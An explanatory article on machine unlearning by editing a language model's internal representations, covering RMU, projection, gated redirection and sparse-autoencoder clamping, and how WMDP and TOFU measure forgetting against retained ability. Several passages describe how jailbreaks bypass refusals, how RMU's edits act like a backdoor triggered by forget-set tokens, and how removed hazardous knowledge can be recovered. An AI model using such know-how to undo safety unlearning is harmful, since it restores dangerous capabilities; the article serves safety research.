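# Machine unlearning by editing internal representations: the forget-retain tradeoff and fair comparisons

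## What it means to make a model forget by editing its representations

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. According to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the changed model should neither exhibit nor retain what a collection of unwanted examples demonstrates, and it should perform as well as before on everything unrelated. Most of the difficulty lies in preserving that unrelated performance, because a language model that answers every question with noise has lost the unwanted knowledge but also everything else it knew.

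Some unlearning methods edit a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes from an input text to predict the next word. Researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that is associated with the unwanted knowledge, then remove or distort that pattern.

### Why people want models to forget

*Unlearning as Ablation*, a 2025 paper on scientific discovery, lists the motives for unlearning that recur across surveys of the field: privacy law, copyright and hazardous knowledge.

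Privacy was the first motivation for unlearning. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. In an opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, EDPB (2024), wrote that a national authority may order a company to erase data it processed unlawfully or, where that is impossible, to erase the whole training dataset or the model itself. In India, the Delhi High Court ruled on May 29, 2026 that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy. The case concerned online court records, but Mishra (2026), in *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle*, reports experts' doubts about how an AI company could comply with such a right, because deleting a record from a database does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

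Copyright holders face the same problem. In California class actions against Nvidia and Runway AI, the plaintiffs want the companies to destroy datasets of videos, according to *AI Reporter* (2026), a digest from the law firm Benesch. If a model has already been trained on a dataset, destroying the dataset does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model.

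The worry with hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, is misuse. Developers normally train a model to refuse such requests, but users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's launch post for a test of hazardous knowledge, presents unlearning as the stronger safeguard, since a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that is no longer there. Barez and colleagues are less hopeful. They consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning because a privacy request points to specific records. Hazardous knowledge has no such clear boundary. Much of it also has good uses, and a model may rebuild what it lost by combining harmless facts it kept.

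The cleanest way to honour any of these requests is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. The resulting model, the retrained reference, was never trained on the unwanted material, so it shows what perfect forgetting would look like. But retraining is very expensive, and a company would have to pay for it again with each new request. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) give this cost as the reason to want methods that change a finished model with comparatively little computation. They add that even finding the material to delete is hard, because training corpora run to trillions of tokens.

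### Activations, the residual stream and directions

Modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A token's activation at a given layer is the vector the model computes for it at that layer.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how the layers connect. Each layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it (in part by drawing on other tokens) and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream. If $x_0$ is a token's starting vector and $\Delta_i$ is what layer $i$ adds, then after layer $\ell$ the stream holds

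$$x_\ell = x_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_\ell .$$

The residual stream has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It does no processing itself, but all layers pass information to one another through it. Information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. An edit to the stream at one layer can therefore affect every later layer, which makes the stream a convenient place to intervene but also makes it easy to cause unintended harm.

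Single coordinates of the stream carry no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a vector $v$ of length one, and the strength of an activation $x$ along it is the dot product $v \cdot x$, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For example, the activation $x = (3, 4, 6)$ has strength $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 + 0 \times 6 = 5$ along the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Subtracting $5v$ removes this component and leaves $(0, 0, 6)$.

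Suppose tokens about virology have high strength along $v$ and other tokens have low strength. Subtracting the component along $v$ then removes a signal that later layers could have used to recall virology. It also removes anything else the model encodes in that direction. A simple way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activation on other texts from the average activation on virology texts. A vector found this way, without a dictionary, is a dense direction, and nearly all of its entries are usually nonzero.

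### Sparse autoencoders

A model seems to represent far more features of text than its activations have numbers, by giving the features overlapping directions. Interpretability researchers call this the superposition hypothesis. If it holds, one dense direction may well mix several features. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate small network that tries to pull them apart by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

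$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, with $n$ numbers, and $f(x)$ is a list of $m$ strengths, where $m$ is much larger than $n$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, the SAE's attempt to rebuild $x$. An SAE feature is one dictionary item together with its strength. The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. He and colleagues use a version called JumpReLU, which keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and replaces it with zero otherwise. A common alternative, Top-K, keeps only the $K$ largest values, as *LangFIR* (2026) explains. Training minimises

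$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0 ,$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them.

Suppose the dictionary has four items: $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each item, with no added constants, and the threshold is 4.5 for every item. For the toy activation $x = (3,4,6)$, the dot products are 3, 4, 6 and 5. Only the last two pass the threshold, so $f(x) = (0, 0, 6, 5)$. The decoder then returns $6 \times (0,0,1) + 5 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 6)$, an exact copy of $x$ built from two items. For $x = (3, 4, 1)$, the dot products are 3, 4, 1 and 5. Only the fourth passes the threshold, so the SAE drops the final 1 and returns $(3, 4, 0)$.

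Real dictionaries are much larger. He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 items for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and aimed for 80 or 160 active features per token. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses SAEs for the older model GPT-2 that have about 32,000 items for activations of 768 numbers, or roughly 43 times as many items as numbers.

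SAEs have two limits that matter for unlearning. First, their reconstructions lose some of the information in the model's activations. When He and colleagues replaced the activations with these reconstructions, the model performed worse, and in the residual stream the drop was markedly larger at layers 2 to 4 than at the first two. Allowing more features to be active generally reduced the drop. Second, the training objective does not require one feature per human topic. A larger dictionary can split a broad feature into narrow ones, and a specific feature can activate in place of a general one on some inputs. A researcher who wants to remove "virology" may find it spread over many features, some of which are also active on harmless biology.

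### Edits while the model runs and edits to the weights

One can edit an activation on the fly, each time the model processes a token, and leave the weights alone. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* contains an example from outside unlearning. Its experimenters choose a set $S$ of SAE features and subtract their contributions from the residual stream at every token:

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,w_i ,$$

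where $w_i$ is the dictionary direction of feature $i$. Both the model and the SAE stay frozen. Subtracting from the original activation, rather than substituting an edited reconstruction, protects whatever the SAE failed to capture. In the toy case $x = (3,4,1)$, subtracting the fourth feature gives $(0,0,1)$, while deleting it from the reconstruction and passing that on gives $(0,0,0)$. Clamping, which holds a chosen SAE feature at a fixed value, often zero or a negative number, is another edit of this kind.

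The alternative is to train the change into the weights. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) do this in *The WMDP Benchmark* with a two-part objective. One part pulls the model's activations on hazardous text towards a chosen target, and the other penalises changes to its activations on ordinary text. Their best-known method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), uses a fixed random vector to set the target.

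Whether an edit is made at run time or trained into the weights affects who can undo it. A run-time edit leaves the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without the edit. This approach suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers. A trained edit is saved in the model file and needs nothing extra at run time, but further training may reverse it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method in their first version does not prevent people from retraining an openly released model to recover the hazardous knowledge.

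### WMDP and MMLU

Any test of unlearning needs a forget set, the data or questions that stand for what the model should lose, and a retain set, which stands for what it should keep. Much of the research on hazardous knowledge takes its forget questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, WMDP. In its published form, Li and colleagues describe 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. (Early accounts give 4,157. According to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, the maintainers removed some questions in April 2024, because some on cybersecurity were too long and some on biology had too little potential for misuse.)

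The questions are a "proxy" for dangerous knowledge because publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers. Academics and technical consultants instead wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge, and specialists removed anything sensitive. To check the substitution, Li and colleagues used 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

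Unlearning does not use the test questions. For biosecurity, Li and colleagues trained on a forget corpus of research papers from which the questions derive, and for cybersecurity on passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. Their retain corpus was general text from Wikipedia. A drop in the WMDP score therefore means that the effect of training on these texts carried over to the test questions.

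Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%, the lowest score expected after complete forgetting. On all 3,668 questions, a guessing model would score within about 1.4 percentage points of 25% in 95% of runs. The score also depends on how the answers are collected. Li and colleagues take whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable, so even a badly broken model tends to score near 25%. The version of *WMDP* in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of tests, requires the model to write out its answer in a set form. A model too damaged to follow that instruction can score far below 25% without having forgotten anything in particular.

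To measure what the model keeps, researchers usually pair WMDP with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of knowledge across many academic subjects. MMLU also has four options per question, so chance accuracy is again 25%. Ideally, unlearning lowers WMDP accuracy to 25% without changing MMLU accuracy.

### TOFU and the retrained reference

WMDP comes with no retrained reference model. Models learn its subject matter during their main training, so building a reference would mean repeating that training on filtered data. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids this problem by using invented knowledge. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers, and then fine-tuned existing models (trained them a little further) on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set consists of 2, 10 or 20 of these authors (1%, 5% or 10%),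 and the others form the retain set. The models learn about these authors only during this short fine-tuning, so building a reference only requires repeating it from the same starting model on the retain set alone.

Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, and afterwards 0.98. A model that was never trained on these authors still scores well above zero because its guesses share words with the true answers. A sensible target for forgetting is therefore the score of a model that never learned the facts, and TOFU's main measure uses such a model as its reference. For each forget question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, adjusted for length. They then compare the ratios of the unlearned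 model with those of the reference using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two distributions differ. The p-value is the "forget quality". A low value means that the test detects a difference between the two models, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats anything above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. A high value is weaker evidence when the forget set is small, because the test can miss a real difference. The 1% version has only 40 questions (*Distribution Preference Optimization*, 2025).

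To test whether the model keeps the knowledge it should, Maini and colleagues use three sets of questions, increasingly distant from the target: the retained fictional authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. They take three measures on each set and combine the nine numbers by harmonic mean into a score called model utility. A single number near zero pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. If eight of the numbers are 0.9 and the ninth is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80 but the harmonic mean is 0.08. However, as *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) points out, TOFU does not test the retained knowledge closest to what the model should forget.

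The first results were poor. Maini and colleagues tried four methods, all of which retrain the model based on its outputs rather than editing its activations directly. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05. Some did with larger forget sets, but the resulting models were unusable, and some produced gibberish after two passes through the data.

### When a forget score falls

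The first version of the WMDP paper, which used the longer question set and a forerunner of RMU called CUT, shows why the forget score means little on its own. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, began at 65.5% on the biosecurity questions and 58.5% on MMLU. An older method, LLMU, lowered the biosecurity score to 59.5% and MMLU to 45.2%, so the model lost more than twice as much general knowledge as hazardous knowledge. CUT lowered the biosecurity score to 29.3% and left MMLU at 57.0%.

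CUT's two scores look far better, and most claims of selective forgetting rest on results like this, but other explanations remain possible. An average over many subjects can hide a large loss in a few of them. The model may have kept the knowledge and lost only the ability to express it in a multiple-choice answer. Pushing the representations equally far in a random direction might have worked as well, in which case the careful choice of direction contributed nothing. And two methods rarely end with the same MMLU score, so comparing their forget scores directly can favor the one that did more damage. What must a researcher show, beyond a lower forget score, before claiming that a method forgets selectively?

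## How the edits are made: dense directions and sparse features

Whether a lower forget score means selective forgetting depends on how the edit changes the activations. The methods are all commonly described as "removal", but they change activations in different ways. Some remove one component of an activation and keep the rest. Others leave the component in place and add a vector so large that later layers can make little use of the original activation. Below, $h$ is a token's activation in the edited model, and $h_0$ is the original model's activation for the same token.

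### RMU and its random target

RMU fine-tunes a model on forget text and retain text at the same time. Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h - h_0\|^2 .$$

The vector $u$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed for the whole run, and the coefficient $c$ sets the length of the target $cu$. The first term is zero when every token of forget text has the activation $cu$, and the second is zero when the layer's activations on retain text are unchanged.

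If $u = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 20$, the target is $(0, 12, 16)$. Two forget tokens with activations $(3,4,6)$ and $(3,4,1)$ both move to $(0,12,16)$, and later layers can no longer distinguish them. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes this as a collapse of the forget set to a single point and proposes the milder aim of removing only the statistical dependence between an activation and the next token. According to a proof in the paper, RMU's forget loss is an upper bound on the milder method's loss. RMU therefore achieves the milder aim, but it also erases everything else the activations held.

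*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports that the small model Gemma-2B chose option A on 62% of questions after RMU, up from 25%. This side effect fits the explanation above, since a model that receives nearly the same vector for every question will tend to give the same answer.

RMU requires choosing a layer, a coefficient and a retain weight. The loss is computed from the activations at one target layer, but training can also change weights in other layers. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the target layer and the set of trainable layers as separate settings, because earlier layers can also affect the activations at the target. Farrell and colleagues trained three layers.

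The coefficient and the retain weight pull against each other wherever the two kinds of text produce the same activation. Suppose some activation $h_0$ turns up equally often in both. The loss is then lowest at the weighted average

$$h = \frac{\alpha_f\,c\,u + \alpha_r\,h_0}{\alpha_f + \alpha_r}.$$

With weights of 1 and 100, the activation moves about 1% of the way to the target. If $c$ is 400, that is still a shift of about 4 units. Whether this matters depends on the norm of the model's activations, so a value of $c$ means little without the model and the layer. Published settings vary widely for this reason. Farrell and colleagues tried coefficients of 100, 200 and 400 with retain weights from 100 to 500 on Gemma-2-2B. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a coefficient of 7.5 and a retain weight of 1,200 for Zephyr-7B.

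### Why a random push produces wrong answers

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue that steering forget activations to a random vector lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. The 2025 paper on random perturbations contains a short derivation of a related point. Let $\ell(h)$ be the model's loss on the correct answer given activation $h$, and add a small random vector $v$ whose entries have mean zero and variance $\mu$. If the loss curves upwards around $h$, then

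$$\mathbb{E}_v[\ell(h+v)] \;\approx\; \ell(h) + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 \ell(h)\big) \;>\; \ell(h),$$

where the trace adds up the curvature over all coordinates. In one dimension, with $\ell(h) = h^2$ and $h = 3$, the loss is 9. A step of one unit up gives 16, a step down gives 4, and the average is 10. Noise in any direction raises the expected loss, whether or not that direction has anything to do with the topic. The derivation assumes a small $v$, however, and RMU's push is not small, so it explains the sign of the effect better than its size.

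Arditi and Chughtai (2024) argue in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* that RMU mostly floods the residual stream with junk when the context is hazardous. When they removed the junk, the model became mostly coherent again and recovered a significant part of its hazardous knowledge.

Nothing in $u$ is specific to biology. The model learns to produce junk only in hazardous contexts because training rewards it for distinguishing forget text from retain text and treating them differently. Huu-Tien and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off. Tokens from the forget set become the triggers, and one of them in an otherwise harmless question can disturb the answer. To make the model less sensitive to stray triggers, Huu-Tien and colleagues add a little random noise to the retain activations during training.

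### Other targets, and why the vector must stay fixed

The residual stream is a running sum, so activations usually grow longer with depth. A target of length 20 may be enormous at an early layer and unremarkable at a late one. That probably explains part of what Huu-Tien and colleagues found in 2024, namely that RMU works less well in middle and later layers. Their Adaptive RMU ties the target to the length of the original activation:

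$$\text{target} = \beta\,\|h_0\|\,u .$$

The vector $h_0 = (3,4,6)$ has a length of about 7.8, so a factor of $\beta = 5$ gives a target of length about 39. If a later layer doubles the activation, the target doubles too.

Another variant, Random Steering Vector (RSV), uses the original activation plus noise as its target, $h_0 + c\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a random vector of length one. Unlike RMU, which moves activations toward a single point, RSV preserves the differences between activations that receive the same shift. With $c\,\epsilon = (0,12,16)$, the activations $(3,4,6)$ and $(3,4,1)$ move to $(3,16,22)$ and $(3,16,17)$, and a linear readout could undo the shift if it were known. If RSV still produces forgetting, then forgetting does not require collapsing activations to one point.

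In *Beyond forgetting*, Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a method with a target of this additive form, $h_0 + c\,w$, on Zephyr-7B. They call it Representational Addition, and $w$ can be a random vector or the direction of some concept. With one random vector for the whole run, accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to chance, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 58.4% to 56.4%. The edited activations had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the originals, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. When they drew a new random vector at every training step, the model forgot almost nothing, with WMDP accuracy at 53.1% and cosine similarity at 0.98.

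They explain the failure by conflicting updates that cancel out, and a line of algebra shows the same thing. A squared loss with a changing target is lowest at the average target. If $w$ points in all directions equally often, its average is zero, and

$$\mathbb{E}_w[h_0 + c\,w] = h_0 .$$

Training then gives the activation no net push. This result does not necessarily apply to plain RMU, whose target lacks the $h_0$ and whose vector $u$ comes from a narrower range. RMU draws each entry of $u$ between 0 and 1, so all entries are positive. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two such vectors drawn independently have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, while two truly random directions would have a similarity near 0. If $u$ were redrawn in plain RMU, the average target would therefore still be well away from zero. Because vectors from different seeds are so similar, rerunning RMU with a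 new seed is also a weak test of whether the direction matters.

Chen and colleagues' variant, SRMU, is meant to disturb only the coordinates that matter for the forget topic. It compares the average activations on forget and retain text coordinate by coordinate and gives each an importance score between 0 and 1. The target is then $c\,(V \odot I)$, where $V$ holds a random sign for every coordinate, $I$ holds the scores, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. But under the loss as written, a coordinate with importance 0 has a target of 0 rather than its old value, so training still pulls it towards zero on forget text.

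### The difference of means and its removal

All the targets so far except concept directions are arbitrary. A difference-of-means direction instead comes from the data. Scaled to length one, and with bars for average activations at one layer, it is

$$d = \frac{\bar h_{\text{forget}} - \bar h_{\text{retain}}}{\|\bar h_{\text{forget}} - \bar h_{\text{retain}}\|}.$$

The edit subtracts each activation's component along this direction:

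$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d .$$

Suppose the forget average is $(4,5,2)$ and the retain average is $(1,1,2)$. The difference is $(3,4,0)$, so $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. After the projection, both averages equal $(0.16, -0.12, 2)$. The method is attractive because this one subtraction always makes the two averages equal, since their whole difference lies along $d$. Single tokens can still differ in every other direction.

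The projection can also do harm. In the example, it changes retain text's component along $d$ from its usual $1.4$ to zero, and later layers may have relied on the usual value. Subtracting $(h \cdot d - 1.4)\,d$ instead would bring forget text down to the retain level, but the plain projection is more common. The projection needs no training, and because it is linear, one can also build it into the weights. If a layer adds $Wa$ to the stream, replacing $W$ with $(I - dd^{\top})W$ stops the layer from writing along $d$.

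Projection depends on the choice of direction in a way that addition does not. Zephyr-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, and removing it changes almost nothing. *Beyond forgetting* gives a lower bound of $1 - 2\exp(-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2)$ on the probability that the dot product of a random unit vector with a given concept direction is below $\epsilon$ in absolute value, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. For $n = 4{,}096$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is about 98.8%.

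The paper's experiments mostly support this. Its ablation method trains the model towards $h_0 - c\,(h_0 \cdot w)\,w$. With a random $w$, WMDP accuracy on Zephyr-7B fell only from 54.4% to 50.2%, whereas adding a random vector brought it to 25.6%. In another comparison, ablating a random direction lowered WMDP to 37.7% and MMLU to 53.8%, which is more than exactly removing an arbitrary component can plausibly do. The strength $c$ may be the reason. Only $c = 1$ removes the component, while $c = 10$ reverses it and makes it nine times as large.

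Huu-Tien and colleagues also added their concept vectors at run time, for every input and without any training. As they raised the strength, WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. The same kind of vector produced selective forgetting when used as a training target but not when simply added at run time, because it was then applied regardless of the input's content.

### Gated redirection

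A separate gate makes that decision. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARD-IT, a method that combines a gate with dense directions and uses no training or gradients.

GUARD-IT does its preparation once for each forget corpus. A small sentence encoder, separate from the language model, turns every forget document into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups the documents by topic. For each cluster $k$, GUARD-IT stores the language model's average activation $\bar h_k$ at one layer. It also stores a single average $\bar h_r$ for the retain corpus. Clustering keeps topics with opposing directions from cancelling out, as they would in a single difference of means.

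When a user sends a query, the sentence encoder compares it with the centre of each cluster. If no similarity reaches a threshold, set at 0.55 for Llama models, the language model runs unchanged. Otherwise the method averages the stored activations of the matching clusters into a vector $p$ and removes the part that $p$ shares with retained content:

$$v = p - \frac{p \cdot \bar h_r}{\|\bar h_r\|^2}\,\bar h_r .$$

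It rescales $v$ to the typical length of an activation, which gives $\hat v$, subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of it, and stretches or shrinks the result to the activation's old length:

$$h' = (h - \alpha \hat v)\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h - \alpha \hat v\|}.$$

In a two-dimensional example with $h = (3,4)$ and $\alpha\hat v = (3,0)$, subtraction gives $(0,4)$, and rescaling to the original length of 5 gives $(0,5)$, so only the activation's direction changes. For Llama models, Turani and colleagues use an $\alpha$ of 0.2 or 0.3. If an activation has typical length and is perpendicular to $\hat v$, these values turn it by about 11 or 17 degrees, respectively.

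*Beyond forgetting* reports that RMU's inventors suspected it works by making forget activations longer, not through any particular direction. GUARD-IT leaves the length unchanged and still lowers the probability of the forgotten answers, at least for TOFU's fictional authors, so longer activations cannot be the only way to lower it.

Two control experiments by Turani and colleagues show that the gate protects retained knowledge, while the rotation changes the probabilities the model assigns to answers. When they applied a single vector to every input, the utility of the smallest Llama model fell to zero. When they kept the gate and replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse, the model kept its utility but still assigned a high probability to the true answers. On the task of forgetting 1% of the authors, the refusal instruction had a forgetting score of 0.13 and the rotation had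 0.68, where higher is better.

### Choosing sparse features

An SAE provides ready-made directions, so the task is to choose among them. Farrell and colleagues run forget text and retain text through the model and measure the share of tokens in each text on which a given feature is active. They discard any feature active on more than a set share of retain tokens, such as 1%. They then rank the remaining features by how often they are active on forget text and select the top 10, 20 or 50.

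Suppose feature A is active on 6% of forget tokens and 3% of retain tokens, feature B on 4% and 0.2%, and feature C on 0.5% and 0.01%. The filter drops A, although it is the most common of the three on forget text, and B ranks ahead of C.

Which features are selected depends heavily on the retain text. Farrell and colleagues use Wikipedia articles on all subjects, where ordinary biology is rare, so a feature for harmless cell biology easily passes the filter. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the benign biology texts that accompany WMDP and lowers the cutoff to 0.01% of tokens. This selects for features that distinguish dangerous from harmless biology, which is closer to the stated aim.

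Counting the tokens on which a feature is active also ignores how strongly it activates. A feature active on 4% of tokens with strength 1 ranks above a feature active on 1% with strength 10. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) instead average the squared activation, which gives these features scores of 0.04 and 1 and reverses their order. They divide the average on forget text by the average on retain text, keep the features whose ratio lies in the top few percent, and take the strongest of these on forget text. The reason for squaring comes from the SAE's error on an activation, $\|h - \hat h\|^2$, whose gradient with respect to the dictionary direction of feature $i$ is $-2 f_i (h - \hat h)$. If the errors are all of similar size, the squared gradient is proportional to $f_i^2$, so a large average on forget text indicates that the feature's direction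 matters for reconstructing that text. Concluding that the feature also matters for the model's answers requires a further assumption, which the paper makes.

Farrell and colleagues tested a more direct method that uses the benchmark questions to select features. For each question, they computed the score of the correct option minus the average score of the wrong ones, and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to this gap. They clamped the 20 strongest candidates one at a time, kept those that changed the answer, and discarded those that worsened answers to unrelated questions. On Gemma-2B, the features selected this way had slightly fewer side effects. Farrell and colleagues warned of overfitting, because the method tunes the edit to multiple-choice questions like those in the test, and also tried selecting features on one part of the questions and testing on another.

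A feature's activity and strength don't show what role it plays. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing one French-specific feature in the model Gemma 3 stopped it from writing French but left its understanding of French intact. Likewise, a feature that activates on virology could affect whether the model talks about virology more than it affects what the model knows.

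### Clamping

Once the features are chosen, clamping replaces their strengths. Let $S$ be the selected set and $w_i$ the dictionary direction of feature $i$. Farrell and colleagues set every selected feature to $-c$ wherever it is active:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S,\; f_i(h) > 0} \big(f_i(h) + c\big)\,w_i .$$

The edit removes the feature's contribution when $c = 0$. When $c = 20$ and the feature has strength 5, the edit subtracts 25 units, five times the amount needed to remove it.

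Farrell and colleagues studied a single feature in the middle of Gemma-2B that is active on text about natural selection, mutation and fitness. They tested its effect on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, where the model gave the correct option, A, a probability above 0.99. Clamping the feature to zero or $-5$ had no noticeable effect. Between $-10$ and $-15$, the probability of A began to fall and that of C to rise, and at about $-20$ the model chose C with a probability above 0.99. Performance on unrelated questions held at values down to $-30$.

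So the edit made the model put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer instead of spreading it over the four options. The edit made the model fail on 19 of the 24 possible orderings of the options. A model that guessed would fail on about 18, so the count alone can't distinguish a confident wrong answer from guessing.

Plain removal fails, possibly because other features and the part of the activation that the SAE does not capture carry the same information, so the answer remains readable after one copy is removed. A large negative value also adds a vector that rarely or never occurs in the model's normal use, which makes clamping rather like RMU with a different trigger. Farrell and colleagues tested this possibility by using the selected features to determine when to intervene but pushing along the directions of randomly chosen features. On Gemma-2-2B, forgetting became much weaker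 and damage to ordinary text increased, so the selected features were useful both as detectors and as directions. On the older Gemma-2B, random directions worked as well as the chosen ones, so the selected features were useful only as detectors.

The effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it is made. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, steered the top features at six layers of a 26-layer Gemma model. The cybersecurity score fell most at layer 3, and the effect shrank in deeper layers. Turani and colleagues also found that the best layer for GUARD-IT was in the first quarter of the model. An early edit passes through more layers, so it has more chances to alter the answer.

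### Deciding when to clamp

Static clamping treats each token separately. If a selected feature is active on one word of a history question, the method applies the full edit at that word, even if nothing else in the question is about biology.

Khoriaty and colleagues made the trigger stricter. Their method Clamp Prime raises the threshold slightly above zero, so that faint activity no longer triggers the edit. In a second method, Refusal Clamp, if any selected feature exceeds the threshold, the edit changes one other feature, which an automatic labelling tool had associated with refusals. The best setting clamps this feature to $-500$, and a negative value should, if anything, suppress refusal, despite the method's name. In a small test with adversarial prompts, the model produced gibberish. The method seems to work by disrupting the model, much as RMU does, and the feature's label may have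 little to do with it.

Muhamed and colleagues decide about the input as a whole. Their dynamic guardrails compute the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active,

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, i \in S : f_i(h_t) > 0\big],$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the input $x$. They set the threshold $\tau$ from retain text, for example at the 95th percentile of $\rho$. If an input of 40 tokens has 10 active ones, then $\rho = 0.25$. With $\tau = 0.1$ the guardrail intervenes, and with $\tau = 0.3$ the model runs untouched. By construction, the 95th percentile lets the guardrail intervene on 5% of the retain text used to set it. On questions closer to the forget topic the rate could be much higher.

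When the guardrail intervenes, it edits more broadly than static clamping, setting every selected feature to $-c$ on every token, whether or not the feature is active. Where the features are inactive, this adds the same dense vector, $-c\sum_{i \in S} w_i$, each time, so the method is in effect a fixed dense edit controlled by a sparse gate.

Muhamed and colleagues also offer a proof that a threshold on $\rho$ is the best possible test for a given rate of false alarms, provided $\rho$ tends to be larger on forget text. The proof needs a stronger condition, that each higher value of $\rho$ is stronger evidence of forget text than the value below it. Otherwise, a different rule could catch more forget text at the same rate of false alarms.

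*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARIA, which uses the SAE only as a detector. For each feature, ARIA records how often it is active in a response, its highest value, and its highest value in the first 64 tokens. A small linear classifier learns from these numbers to recognise forget-related responses, and ARIA replaces any response it flags with "I don't know". The model's activations are unchanged, so editing has no side effects and all errors come from the detector. If $\epsilon_f$ is the share of forget cases it misses and $\epsilon_r$ the share of retain cases it flags, then the expected leakage is at most $\epsilon_f$ times the worst possible leakage, and the expected damage is at most $\epsilon_r$ times the worst possible damage. This is the clearest guarantee any of these methods has, but it covers only the filtered output, because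 the underlying model still contains the knowledge to be forgotten.

### What the dictionary itself costs

An edit that passes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ in place of $h$ loses the remainder $e = h - \hat h$ on every token, even when it changes no features. Farrell and colleagues found that replacing Gemma-2-2B's activations with SAE reconstructions raised the average prediction loss on web text by 0.86 for the base model and 0.89 for the chat version. Because the loss is logarithmic, an increase of 0.89 means that the probability the model gives the actual next token falls by a factor of about 2.4, on geometric average. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) saw the same effect on TOFU, where full reconstruction harmed performance on retained and general text before they removed any features.

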